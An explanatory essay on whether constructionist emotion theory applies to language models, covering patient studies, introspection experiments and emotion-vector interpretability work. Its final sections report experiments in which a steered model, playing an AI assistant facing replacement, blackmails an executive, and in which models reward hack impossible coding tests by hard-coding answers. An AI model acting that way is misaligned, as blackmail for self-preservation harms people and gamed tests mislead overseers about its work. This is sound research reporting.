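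Later studies did not find the same general loss. In 1988, Chwalisz, Diener and Gallagher compared people with spinal injuries to other wheelchair users and to people without disabilities. The injured people still described intense emotions, and many said their fear had grown stronger since the injury. In 1991, Bermond and colleagues found no general decline in 37 patients. Hohmann's results may have reflected ageing, life in hospital or his own expectations as the interviewer. But the later studies also relied on people's memories of how they felt before their injuries, and such memories are not very reliable.

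A spinal injury does not block all signals from the body to the brain. The vagus nerve carries signals from the heart, lungs and gut to the brain without passing through the spinal cord. Hormones reach the brain in the blood, and people can still feel their faces. Studies of people with these injuries therefore show that emotion can persist after a large loss of bodily feedback, but not what would happen without any.

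Pure autonomic failure interrupts the process at a different point. In this rare disease, people gradually lose the nerves through which the brain controls the heart, blood vessels and sweat glands. They can feel their bodies, but their bodies respond very little to stress. Critchley, Mathias and Dolan studied patients in 2001 and reported a subtle blunting of emotional experience, along with altered activity in brain areas that represent the state of the body. In 2004, Heims and colleagues found that patients did about as well as healthy people on tests of social and emotional judgement. These tests measure understanding more than feeling, so the results do not contradict the earlier report.

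Drugs and hunger affect healthy people's feelings in the direction one would expect if the body contributes to them. Lindquist cites experiments in which people felt less negative after a stressful speech if they had taken propranolol, which blocks some effects of adrenaline, and hungry people felt more negative after a frustrating experience. But propranolol also enters the brain, so it could work there directly. Both findings concern how bad people felt, so neither shows that a change in the body can turn one emotion into another, as the change from a tight stomach to warm hands did in the worked example.

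### Whether prediction is enough

A constructionist can explain most of this by giving prediction a larger role than signals from the body. If felt bodily states largely reflect what the brain expects, as Barrett and Simmons suggest, a person with a spinal injury can still feel fear because the brain still predicts it. The injury blocks signals that would correct the prediction, but those signals are not its main source.

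It is less clear what happens when the signals contradict the prediction. The University of Padua's *How do we construct emotions?*, a summary of a handbook chapter that Barrett co-wrote, describes predictions about the body as producing emotional experience if they are confirmed. In someone with pure autonomic failure, the brain predicts a racing heart but receives signals of a steady one, so by this description the person's fear should fade. But the fear would continue if the brain learned to ignore the signal, which amounts to setting w close to zero, or learned that fear now comes with a steady heartbeat.

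The theory is therefore compatible with patients keeping their emotions, losing them or having them slightly blunted. It would be easier to test if its supporters estimated in advance how much weight a patient's brain puts on bodily signals, and used this to predict how much emotion the patient would lose.

Critics take the survival of emotion after spinal injury as a sign that constructionists have overrated the body. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) presents Barrett's emphasis on interoception as conflicting with the evidence on James's theory. It favours Rolls's theory that an emotion is a state produced by a reward or a punishment that gives an animal a goal to act on. Someone with a spinal injury can still recognize a threat and want to avoid it, so Rolls would expect fear to remain. So would many appraisal theorists and supporters of dedicated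 emotion circuits, because the injury leaves the brain intact.

James's approach also has defenders. Damasio argued in the 1990s that emotional feelings depend on the brain's maps of the body, but that the brain can sometimes activate those maps as if the body had changed. Feeling can therefore remain linked to the body through these maps even when the body itself has not changed. This account is close to the constructionist reply, and the patient studies provide little basis for distinguishing the two.

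The patients' descriptions of their feelings might be more informative than their ratings of how strong those feelings are. Hoemann and Barrett think that a mental event seems like an emotion when the brain emphasizes changes in the body, and like a thought when it emphasizes ideas. On this view, the anger without heat that Hohmann's patient described would lie somewhere between an emotion and a thought. Rolls could reply that the man still had the goal of stopping an injustice and so was simply angry. Barrett and colleagues would not accept that the injury had removed his feelings and spared the emotion itself, because they reject any division of emotion into bodily states and the feelings that arise from them.

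On the evidence so far, a person can have an emotion with much less feedback from the body than usual. Bodily signals seem to affect how strong or unpleasant the emotion is, but there is little direct evidence that they determine which emotion it is. This makes a language model's lack of a heartbeat somewhat less decisive than it would be on a strict reading of Barrett's formula. But the patients in these studies had years of experience feeling their hearts race before they became ill or injured, and they learned what fear is during that time. Their brains could go on predicting sensations they had once received.

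## What a language model has in place of bodily sensation

Unlike the patients who lost bodily feedback, a language model has no earlier sensations to draw on. But bodily signals, b in the formula for categorization, mattered because they could confirm or correct the concept that the situation suggested, and something other than bodily signals might do that for a model.

Four things could take the place of bodily sensation in a language model: words about a body in the prompt, information about the model's task, the model's own activations, and an artificial signal added by designers. To fill this role, a signal should first arise independently of the emotion concept, because a signal produced by the concept is not evidence that the concept is right. Second, it should be able to count against the concept. For example, if a woman waiting outside an interview room has warm hands and a relaxed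 stomach, she is more likely to be excited than afraid. Third, it should concern the system's own condition. If the woman sees another candidate trembling, she learns something about the interview, but the trembling is not her own sensation.

Even a human heartbeat is not fully independent of a person's concepts, since a concept can speed it up. But it also depends on whether the person has just climbed four flights of stairs or drunk two coffees, so it can differ from what the brain predicted.

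### Words about a body

The prompt about the closed door mentions a racing heart. Whoever wrote the prompt chose those words, so they do not depend on the concept that the model activates, and they can contradict it. If the prompt had described the woman's hands as warm and her stomach as relaxed, the model might have written an eager speech for her. But the racing heart is the woman's, and nothing in the model's own condition makes the sentence true or false, so the description remains part of the situation.

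A description also provides no new bodily information after it ends, whereas a real person's heart is still beating when the panel asks its first question. If the model continues the scene and writes that the woman's mouth has gone dry, it has derived that detail from the situation and the concept, so the detail is not independent of them either.

Models nevertheless learn a lot about bodily feeling from text. In *Language-Specific Representation of Emotion-Concept Knowledge Causally Supports Emotion Inference*, Li, Su and colleagues (2023) studied RoBERTa, an older model that learned by filling in missing words. For each of 27 emotions, they left the model's weights unchanged and trained a prompt that made it answer yes or no to whether a passage expressed that emotion. Accuracy ranged from 68 per cent for realization to 96 per cent for gratitude.

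The researchers also had people rate emotions on 14 attributes, including core affect, typical facial expressions and judgements about the cause. They looked for neurons that grouped the emotions the same way as the ratings. For example, if people rated fear and anger as equally arousing, a neuron related to arousal should respond similarly to the prompts for both. They found such neurons for all 14 attributes. Disrupting the 4,000 neurons most closely related to an attribute reduced the model's accuracy more than disrupting 4,000 random ones. Arousal was among the 12 attributes that made a measurable contribution.

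A model can learn from text how arousing an emotion is and use this to recognize the emotion, though some of this knowledge may come from the labelled examples used to train the prompts. Li and colleagues compare this to people blind from birth, who know fairly well which colours resemble each other because they have heard others talk about colour. The comparison also shows the limits of such knowledge, since a model may represent fear as highly arousing without being aroused, just as someone may know that orange is close to red without having seen either.

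In *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) had four of OpenAI's GPT models from 2023 and 2024 rate 3,611 English words from 0 to 5 for how strongly each evokes six senses, including interoception. The models received the same instructions as people in an earlier study. GPT-4o, for example, gave *teatime* 4.4 for taste and 2.2 for interoception.

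GPT-4 and GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with people's, but the models tended to connect words with too many of the senses and relied on loose associations of meaning. GPT-4o can process sound and video as well as text and images, yet it did no better than GPT-4, which takes only text and images. A model would learn little about interoception from sound or video, because cameras and microphones do not sense the inside of a body.

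In *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, Xu and colleagues compared language models with human ratings of about 4,400 words. The match was closest for features that involve neither the senses nor movement, such as valence, worse for sensory features, and worst for features related to movement. Models may therefore represent the unpleasantness of fear more accurately than its effects on the stomach.

How much this matters depends on what makes different instances count as the same emotion. *Emotionless Animals?* (Birch, 2024) distinguishes two versions of constructionism. In Barrett's version, instances of fear need not share any sensation. Fleeing from a bear and freezing at an email about a job application both count as fear because of what they mean in people's social lives, much as coins, banknotes and numbers on a screen all count as money.

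Birch prefers a version in which emotion concepts resemble concepts of smells. Many different mixtures of molecules smell of citrus, so no single ingredient defines the smell, but each mixture has one of several patterns that the nose can detect. Fear might similarly correspond to any of several patterns of nervous system activity, which a creature learns to recognize from the inside.

Birch proposed that fear might be a concept like citrus, which sorts sensations, rather than an abstract one like money. The proposal was meant to accommodate animals, since a mouse probably cannot learn a concept as abstract as money but might learn to sort its own sensations. It weakens the case for language models, which could learn from text alone what counts as fear if the concept is like money. If fear is like citrus, a model is like someone who has read a great deal about perfume but never smelled any.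 Birch thinks the evidence does not yet settle which version is right. Even on Barrett's version, which treats fear like money, learning the concept from text would not give the model any bodily signals to apply it to.

### News about the task

Language models increasingly carry out long tasks, such as writing and testing software, and receive reports on their progress. Some of these reports are more directly about the model than a sentence about a woman's heart is.

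Sofroniew and colleagues describe an internal session with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The model had used much of its token budget, the amount of text it could process, before finishing the job. It wrote in its reasoning that it had reached 501,000 tokens and needed to be efficient. At this point the "desperate" vector became more active, and the "happy" vector, which had been active when the model wrote that the user wanted to continue, became less active.

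A token budget is somewhat like the bodily resources that the brain regulates in Barrett's theory, because a model with few tokens left can do less in the rest of its session. The number of tokens used also rises regardless of which emotion concept is active, and it can be evidence against a cheerful assessment of how the work is going.

However, the evidence is only one transcript, which the researchers chose as an illustration. The "desperate" vector raises the scores of words such as "urgent", so some of its activity may have been preparation for writing about efficiency rather than a response to the number. Researchers could check this by changing only the number, as Sofroniew and colleagues did with the Tylenol doses.

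In another transcript, the model had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers. One of the tests had an unrealistically short time limit. In a run of the same task, Python's built-in method took about 0.0005 seconds for 100,000 numbers, while the limit was 0.0001 seconds. The activity of the "desperate" vector was fairly low while the model read the task and made its first attempt. It rose after the first failed test and stayed high as further attempts failed. It fell when the model found a trick that passed the tests, rose somewhat as the model checked the trick, and then fell again.

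A failed test is independent of the model's emotion concepts because a computer runs the code and measures the time. It can also contradict the model, which had proposed the built-in method as the fastest solution, so it is quite similar to a prediction error. But the result describes the code. The model receives only this result, while a programmer whose test fails may also feel a knot in the stomach. On the constructionist account, the result is part of the situation and the knot is a sensation to be categorized.

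The token count is more plausibly about the model's own condition, but the model receives it as text, just as it would receive a statement about someone else's budget. The model would probably respond to a false count if the software displayed one. People can also be misled about their bodies, as Valins showed when he played men false heartbeats, but the men's own hearts kept sending signals. It is unclear whether a model has any other way to tell how much of its budget is left.

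### The model's own activations

If anything in a language model concerns the model's own condition, its activations do, because they are inside it. The model uses them in every calculation, but a film-review classifier also uses its activations, and nobody would say it senses itself. To find out whether a language model can do more than use its activations, researchers have tested whether it can report on them.

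In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added a vector for a concept to a model's activations. To find the vector for "dust", for example, he recorded the activations when the model was asked to tell him about dust and subtracted the average activations for other words. He told the model that he could inject thoughts into its mind and would do so on some trials, and asked whether it detected one.

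Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models Lindsey tested, detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20 per cent of trials when he used the best injection strength and the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. Neither model reported detecting anything in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, since otherwise it could have inferred the concept from its own words. To check whether the injections simply made the model say yes, he also asked unrelated questions to which the right answer was no, and the injections did not increase the number of yes answers.

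Most trials failed. In one, the model denied detecting anything after Lindsey injected "ocean", but added that the ocean remained calm. The explanation in the prompt also seems to have helped. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of positive answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but only 2 of the 50 answers suggested awareness of the concept. In some successful trials, the model also described an emotional reaction to the injection. Lindsey could not determine from the experiment whether these descriptions were accurate.

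An injected vector passes all three tests, at least when the model detects it. The experimenter adds it regardless of the context, it may conflict with everything in the prompt, and it changes the model's own activations. But a model in ordinary use receives no injections, so the experiment shows at most that some models could respond to such a signal if there were one.

Later studies have repeated the basic result in models that outsiders can inspect. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reproduced it in a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family. The researchers injected the concept only while the model processed the first part of the conversation. They examined both the answers the model gave and the scores it assigned to possible answers.

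Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that two large open models could detect that something had been injected without identifying what it was. The models tended to guess concrete, pleasant concepts, and correct guesses came later in the answer. This is a little like core affect, in which a person can feel that something is wrong without knowing what it is. But core affect is also pleasant or unpleasant, and these results give no reason to think that the models detected either quality.

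Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, questioned whether the models detect injections at all. In Lindsey's experiment, the trials with an injection are the only unusual ones, so a model could succeed by detecting that something is odd. Singh and colleagues added trials that left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept.

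Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, but they often classified these trials as injections too. When Singh and colleagues offered "manipulation of the text" as a third answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. They could not test Lindsey's Claude models, which might do better. They concluded that the published successes do not establish introspection, but they did not rule it out.

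Singh and colleagues' second criticism may matter more for emotion. It concerns an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, who called their method biofeedback after the technique of showing people readings from their own bodies. They gave a model sentences with labels derived from its own activations, and it learned to predict the labels for new sentences. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier could do as well using only the model's initial numbers for each token, which don't yet reflect context. When they replaced the labels with ones unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, the model did little better than always giving the most common answer. It had apparently predicted the original labels from the sentences rather than from its activations. Asking a chatbot how it feels after a sad story raises the same difficulty, because the story alone suggests an answer.

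### Asking a model how it feels

Several developers and researchers ask models to rate their feelings with a number. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) compared such ratings with measured activations in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They recorded 100 conversations per model and looked for directions in the activations for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. After each reply, they asked the model to rate one of these states from 0 to 9, then removed the question and answer before the conversation continued.

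Over ten turns, the models' ratings of their wellbeing, interest and focus rose on average, while the activations for these states fell. Even where ratings and activations were reliably and positively related, activations measured before the question explained only 2.0 per cent of the variation in the ratings, compared with 13.6 per cent for activations measured after it.

Asking the model about its emotions shifted its activations by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the user's real next message, and a question about the length of the previous reply shifted them just as much. Asking people about their emotions can change those emotions too, but their hearts keep sending signals while they consider the question.

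Activations influenced the ratings. When Martorell and Bianchi strengthened or weakened the direction for a state, the model's rating of that state usually changed as expected, by an average of 0.9 to 2.1 points depending on the state. But the rating was most strongly related to the matching direction in only 9 of the 32 combinations of model and state. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the rating of wellbeing was related much more closely to the activations for interest than to those for wellbeing. Larger models did no better, although none was as large as the ones Lindsey tested.

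A language model's poor reports of its activations do not rule them out as a substitute for bodily sensation. The brain predicts bodily signals without a person's awareness, and someone who cannot count their own heartbeats can still be afraid. A model might likewise use a signal it cannot report. The more serious problem is that its activations add no information to what is already in the text.

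### Where corrections can come from

During ordinary use, a language model's weights, the internal settings it learned in training, stay fixed. Its activations therefore depend only on the text in its context, apart from small rounding differences. If b now stands for the model's activations and s for all the text so far, then b is a function of s, and

P(c | s, b) = P(c | s)

Someone who knew the text and the weights could calculate the activations, so observing the activations would not change the probability of any concept. Observing the woman's heartbeat could change it, because her heartbeat depends partly on how much coffee she had drunk, which no description of the door and the panel would reveal.

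The activations are still useful, because later layers depend on what earlier layers have worked out, as they did when the model combined a dose with the name of a drug. But the model cannot use them to detect that the text has given the wrong impression. Of the three tests, the activations pass the one that requires a signal to concern the model's own condition, but fail the one that requires it to arrive independently of the text.

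Something new does enter when the software chooses the next token, because it usually chooses partly at random, and the model then treats the token like the words of the prompt. The earlier idealized example, with its invented numbers, shows how much this can matter. With the panel behind the door, joy had a probability of only 0.1, but a joyful speech was 20 times as likely as a nervous one to begin with "finally". If the software happens to pick that word, the probability of joy becomes

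0.1 × 0.20 / (0.1 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.69

The model's unlikely first word has made joy the best guess about the speaker's emotion, so the rest of the speech will probably be joyful too. A nervous person who blurted out the same word would still have a tight stomach, which could bring her back to nervousness. In the model, only the prompt could counteract the word.

A model can sometimes correct itself by rereading what it wrote. In one of Lindsey's trials, the model started to deny detecting an injected thought, wrote "amphitheaters" mid-sentence, remarked that this was odd and then reported the injection.

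Another of his experiments shows that earlier activations can help with this. He inserted the word "bread" into a conversation where it did not fit, as if the model had written it. When he asked about the word, the model described it as an accident. When he also injected the vector for bread into the activations before that word, the model described it as intended and gave a reason for it. The model appears to compare its output with what it had been about to write. The human equivalent would be hearing oneself say the wrong word. This comparison can reveal a slip, but it does not show whether nervousness was the right reading of the situation.

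To correct its concept of the emotion, the model needs new information from outside, such as a reply from the user or a result from a software tool. A user might tell the model that the woman is looking forward to the interview. This would correct the concept as effectively as any bodily sensation, but it would still be information about the situation.

### A signal added by design

Designers could give an artificial system an extra input that stands in for the body. *Emergent Communication for Co-constructed Emotion Between Embodied Agents via Collective Predictive Coding* describes a test of this with two simulated agents rather than language models. Each agent is a program that compresses its input into a few numbers and sorts the results into categories without being given the categories.

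The input came from videos of actors speaking in eight emotional tones, including calm, angry and fearful. Each agent treated the actors' facial movements and voices as its own reactions to an event. It also received a simulated core affect, two numbers for valence and arousal that changed over time according to

dX = θ(μ − X) dt + σ dW

Here X is the current valence or arousal, μ is a target and θ sets how quickly X moves towards the target. The last term adds random fluctuations of size σ. The researchers chose the targets for each emotion. For a happy video, the targets were 0.9 for valence and 0.5 for arousal, and for a fearful one they were −0.8 and 0.7.

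In some runs, the agents also communicated. One agent proposed a category for what both were observing, and the other was more likely to accept the proposal if it fit its own data. The table shows averages over ten runs. The first two rows show how well each agent's categories matched the emotions the actors had been told to portray, and the last two show how much the agents agreed with each other. On both measures, 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

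| Measure | With simulated core affect | Face and voice only |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the actors' emotions, communicating (agents A and B) | 0.41 and 0.35 | 0.19 and 0.20 |
| Match with the actors' emotions, not communicating (agents A and B) | 0.28 and 0.21 | 0.14 and 0.17 |
| Agreement between the agents, communicating | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Agreement between the agents, not communicating | 0.01 | 0.00 |

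When the agents communicated, simulated core affect roughly doubled how well they matched the videos' emotion labels. This improvement is not surprising, because the researchers generated the signal from those same labels. Unlike a real heartbeat, which does not come labeled with an emotion, the signal gave the agents a noisy version of the correct answer.

In one variation, the researchers reversed the signal for happiness in agent B, so that happy videos produced an unpleasant, quiet state. The match with the actors' emotions was 0.43 for agent A and 0.41 for agent B, no worse than before. The researchers take this as evidence that agents with different bodies can arrive at shared emotion categories. The result also suggests that the signal helped by making the videos easier to tell apart, and that it hardly mattered whether happiness came with a pleasant or unpleasant state.

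The agent receives the simulated signal separately from the category it infers, and in principle the signal could contradict the face and voice. In this experiment it never pointed to a different emotion, because all three came from the same label. The signal also probably does not describe the agent's own condition, since nothing happens to an agent when its valence falls and it can do nothing to raise it. In a person, low blood pressure can cause fainting, and the brain can act to prevent this. The researchers acknowledge that their core affect is artificial and propose using measurements from real bodies instead. Those measurements would not depend on the label, but they would describe a human body rather than the agent's own condition.

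A better signal for a language model would measure something that the model's work uses up and that affects how well the model can continue. The token budget comes close. To be more than reported information, the budget would have to reach the model continuously, without the model having to read about it, and the model would have to learn from experience how different kinds of work change the budget. Designers could then test whether the same prompt leads to a different emotion concept when the signal differs.

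## Whose emotion it is, how long it lasts and what it changes

Suppose a language model is speaking as the woman outside the interview room, and its activations resemble the emotion vector for "nervous". In a person, nervousness belongs to someone, lasts for a while and affects what that person does. Researchers have good evidence that emotion vectors affect what a model does. It is much less clear whether the emotion belongs to anyone or whether it lasts.

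### The present speaker and the other speaker

Constructionists think that people use the same concepts to have emotions and to perceive them in others. The woman becomes nervous by applying her concept of nervousness to her own racing heart, and if the head of the panel's hands are shaking, she can see him as nervous by applying the same concept to them. In 2006, Lindquist, Barrett and colleagues reported evidence for the claim about perception. People became slower or less accurate at judging emotions in faces after repeating an emotion word aloud thirty times, which temporarily weakens its meaning.

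A model that writes dialogue has to distinguish the emotions of different speakers. To find out how Claude Sonnet 4.5 does this, Sofroniew and colleagues generated conversations between a human and an AI assistant and randomly assigned each speaker an emotion, such as an excited human and a melancholy assistant. For each emotion, they derived four vectors, one for each combination of who had the emotion and whose turn it was.

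The vector for the current speaker's emotion was much the same whether the human or the assistant was speaking, and so was the vector for the other speaker's emotion. But the current-speaker and other-speaker vectors were nearly perpendicular to each other. The researchers got very similar vectors when they replaced the human and the assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2".

These vectors work a little like the words "I" and "you", which refer to different people depending on who is talking. While the woman answers the panel, the present-speaker vector represents her nervousness. When the head of the panel replies, the other-speaker vector represents her nervousness and the present-speaker vector represents his mood. A person's emotion, by contrast, remains their own when someone else starts talking. Sofroniew and colleagues found no vectors reserved for the assistant, but could not rule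 them out.

The other-speaker vectors also seem to partly represent a reaction to the other speaker's emotion. The researchers gave the model the message "Hi, Claude." and added one of these vectors to its activations. With the vector for an angry other speaker, the model apologized for the inconvenience. With the one for a frightened other speaker, it told the user that they were safe. Some of the replies were barely coherent, but the geometry of the vectors is consistent with the clearer ones. The present-speaker vectors closest to "the other speaker is angry" were "sorry", "guilty" and "docile". For a nervous other speaker, they were "impatient", "grumpy" and "irritated".

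A model's reply therefore need not express the user's emotion. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), Bollepally, Yamauchi and West found that Llama-3.2-3B's replies resembled the user's emotion less than the user's message did in 77 per cent of 200 cases. The drop was largest for furious and angry users, while replies to grateful users resembled gratitude slightly more than the users' messages did. The researchers ran the text of each reply through the model by itself, so the result describes the tone of the replies and does not show whether the model still represented the user's anger while writing them.

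### Having, perceiving or imagining

When the model voices the woman, the closest human case is probably imagining an emotion from the inside, as participants in the 2011 brain-imaging study did when they listened to scenes about "you". The model does not have her nervousness in the constructionist sense, because it has no bodily sensations to categorize. But it does more than perceive her nervousness, because the active vector affects the words it is about to write for her.

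Those participants still had their own feelings while they imagined the scenes, just as an actor with toothache can play a contented man and still feel the toothache. Researchers have not found a second, underlying state like this in a language model that is voicing an emotion. It is hard to call the voiced emotion a pretence when no real emotion is known to lie behind it, and equally hard to say who has it.

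A model steered towards an emotion may not attribute that emotion to itself. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) tested this by steering models towards pain and asking them about their state during steering. Llama answered that nothing had changed in 93.6 per cent of its reports, Qwen2.5-7B in 78.1 per cent and Qwen2.5-32B in all of them. The researchers then showed the steered models' answers to an unsteered model as if someone else had written them. It recognized pain in 15 to 79 per cent of the answers, depending on the setup. In the setup that produced the 79 per cent figure, the steered model had named pain only 2.2 per cent of the time.

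The pain affected the models' writing enough for a reader to notice it, but the models seldom reported it as their own. People sometimes sound angry while denying that they are, so a missing report does not prove that a state is absent. But the scarcity of reports does count against the idea that these models categorize their own activations as an emotion the way a person categorizes a racing heart.

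### Playing a role

In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds proposed describing a chatbot's apparent beliefs and feelings as those of a character it is playing. They added that at each point the model can continue as any of the many characters that fit the conversation so far, and that picking the next token narrows the range.

Their example is the game of twenty questions. A chatbot may say it has thought of an object and then answer yes or no to each question. If the user regenerates the final answer, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers, because it had not selected a particular object at the start.

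The same may be true of an emotion. If the woman is waiting outside her sister's door and the prompt does not say how they parted, the model may write a joyful speech on one run and a fearful one on the next. It would be misleading to say that she is secretly joyful or fearful before the first word is written. In many prompts, though, the emotion is probably close to settled by then, since the emotion vectors active in Claude just before a reply were good predictors of those active in the reply itself.

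Sofroniew and colleagues disagree with people who dismiss a model's emotions as "just" role-play. They argue that the assistant is itself a role and that the model does all its work by playing it, so what the model has learned about how desperate characters behave can affect how the assistant behaves. Shanahan and colleagues similarly warned that a chatbot playing a character with a survival instinct could do as much harm as a threatened human.

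This is a good reason to take the role's emotions seriously, but it is about their effects and does not show that anyone has them. It also suggests that the woman and the assistant differ mainly in what happens to their words. If the woman writes an angry email, it stays in the story, but if the assistant writes one, software may send it. The emotion vectors could be the same in both cases.

### How long the state lasts

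*SCoPE* (2026) summarizes psychological research on emotional inertia, the tendency of a person's emotional state to carry over into what they feel next. The state then fades back towards a baseline at a speed that depends on the person and the situation. Someone who has just received terrible news will still be sad while reading a cheerful sentence.

By contrast, Sofroniew and colleagues describe the emotion vectors in Claude as local, meaning that they mostly represent the emotion that matters for the current phrase or the next one. If the woman pauses to explain where she parked her car, the vector for "nervous" may become much less active, even though a reader would still think she was nervous.

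The researchers therefore looked for a different pattern that would represent a speaker's emotion all the time, whatever the speaker was talking about. They generated dialogues that began with a description of a character's emotional state. In some, the character then expressed the emotion, and in others hid it or did something unrelated. They trained a classifier to identify which of 15 emotions the character had from the activations during the character's turns, and tested it on held-out dialogues. Random guessing would have been right 6.7 per cent of the time.

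| What the character did | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expressed the emotion | 71% |
| Hid the emotion | 76% |
| Talked about a neutral topic | 39% |
| Wrote a story | 76% |
| Discussed other people | 83% |

These figures are weak evidence for a lasting state, because the classifier did not work on ordinary text. When the researchers ran it over a large collection of documents, the passages that activated its emotion directions most strongly had little emotional content, and even these activations were weak. The classifier had probably learned peculiarities of the generated dialogues. Its accuracy was also by far the lowest on the neutral conversations, which come closest to the case of the sad person reading a cheerful sentence.

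The researchers also looked for vectors that represent hidden emotions. They wrote dialogues in which a speaker felt one emotion and showed another, such as a man desperate for a promotion who calmly tells a colleague that the right person got it. But the resulting vectors were most active when someone denied an emotion, for example by saying "I am not angry". When the researchers added the vector for hidden fear to the activations of a model voicing a man whose creditor had threatened to kill him, the man said he was not afraid of anything. The vectors seem to represent the act of concealing an emotion rather than the concealed emotion.

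### Recalling a state instead of holding it

A model may not need to hold an emotion continuously, because it can look it up in earlier tokens. At every layer, the attention step computes two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value. For a later token, it also computes a query, compares it with the keys of the earlier tokens, and draws most heavily on the values of those whose keys match best. The keys and values of the whole conversation stay available, so a token late in the woman's speech can retrieve her nervousness from the sentence about the panel.

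Sofroniew and colleagues saw signs of such retrieval in 16 short texts about two people with different emotions. When a later sentence mentioned one of them again, for instance as "her", the vector for that person's emotion became active again in the later layers, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. They suggest that an assistant may seem to stay in one mood because it repeatedly activates similar emotion concepts. They doubt that persistence is the right test of emotion in a system built this way, and note that their methods could have missed a lasting state.

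Human emotions probably depend partly on recall too. A grieving person may forget the loss for a moment and feel it again when something brings it to mind. But bodily changes also outlast their cause. If someone told the woman that the interview was cancelled, her heart would take a while to slow down, and she might snap at the next person she met. A model has only the text, so if a user deletes the sentence about the panel and runs the prompt again, none of the earlier nervousness remains.

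As long as the earlier text remains, it can have a strong hold on what follows. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) measured this for behaviours such as refusing requests, agreeing too readily with users and stating falsehoods. At each turn, a model either shows a given behaviour (+) or does not (−). The measure of carryover adds the probabilities that it stays as it was:

carryover = P(+ | +) + P(− | −)

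If the previous turn made no difference, the two probabilities would add up to 1. Their sum averaged 1.31, so the models tended to continue their earlier behaviour. These behaviours are not emotions, but a similar tendency could keep a nervous character nervous for many turns. Such persistence could also come from a model imitating its own earlier replies, without any lasting inner state.

Designers can also build in a lasting state. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) gave an agent a separate record of its affect and updated that record at each turn from its previous value. After hostile messages, the agent's affect recovered gradually, and it depended on earlier events as well as the latest message. A version that worked out its affect afresh at every turn showed neither effect. Both effects therefore came from the stored state,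 which the researchers had to supply.

An ordinary model does carry tendencies from one conversation to the next, because training stores them in the weights. In a person, we would call such a tendency temperament rather than an emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude before and after post-training and found that the later version had more activity in vectors such as "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" and less in "playful" and "enthusiastic". When a user asked how it felt about the possibility that Anthropic would stop offering it, the earlier version wrote that it would accept the decision, while the later version wrote that there was something unsettling about obsolescence.

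### Steering preferences

To find out whether emotion vectors affect what Claude does, Sofroniew and colleagues first measured its preferences. They described 64 activities, from explaining science in simple terms to helping someone defraud elderly people, and asked the model to choose between them in all 4,032 ordered pairs. They converted the choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping with the fraud scored 583.

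Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to have high scores (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to have low ones (−0.74). The researchers then steered half of the activities by adding a vector to the activations at the words describing them. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that would otherwise win half of its comparisons with a rival would win about 77 per cent of them with "blissful" added and 15 per cent with "hostile" added.

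Feeling good about something also makes people more likely to choose it. But steering may have changed how the model interpreted the activity. When the researchers steered it with "blissful" at a strength of 0.3 and asked it to describe what defrauding the elderly was like, it called the fraud delightful and heartwarming. At 0.5, the strength used in the preference experiment, it no longer mentioned fraud and wrote about brightening someone's day. So at least some of the change in preferences may come from a distorted reading of the options.

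### Steering towards desperation

The experiments on misconduct used much weaker steering, at strengths of 0.1 or less. In one scenario, the model plays Alex, an AI assistant at a company, and discovers from emails that a new system is about to replace it. It also learns that Kyle, the executive in charge of the replacement, is having an affair. The model can do nothing or threaten to reveal the affair unless Kyle calls off the replacement. The researchers used an earlier snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the released version so often recognized the scenario as a test that it never blackmailed Kyle.

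Without steering, the model blackmailed Kyle in 22 per cent of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector at a strength of 0.05 raised the rate to 72 per cent, and subtracting it lowered the rate to zero. Adding the "calm" vector also lowered the rate to zero, while subtracting it raised the rate to 66 per cent.

The other experiment used seven programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. A model can report this, or it can cheat, for instance by writing the expected answers into the program, which is called reward hacking. The rate of reward hacking rose from about 5 per cent with "desperate" subtracted at a strength of 0.1 to about 70 per cent with it added at the same strength. The same change with "calm" lowered the rate from about 65 per cent to about 10 per cent. Without steering, the model cheated in 30 per cent of runs on the list-adding task with the unrealistic time limit.

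These results are hard to explain by how pleasant each emotion is alone, since both "happy" and "sad" made blackmail less common. Moderate anger made blackmail more common, but with strong anger the model told the whole company about the affair and so had nothing left to threaten Kyle with. Subtracting "nervous" also increased blackmail, and the model then justified it confidently, with few moral doubts. Readers can recognize each of these patterns, as one would expect if the vectors carry what the model learned about how people in these states act.

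The emotion did not always show in the text. With the "desperate" vector added, one transcript of the list task reads like calm technical work until the model cheats. With the "calm" vector subtracted, the model wrote in capitals and asked whether it was supposed to cheat. A vector can therefore change a decision without changing the tone, so its effect on behaviour is not limited to emotional vocabulary.

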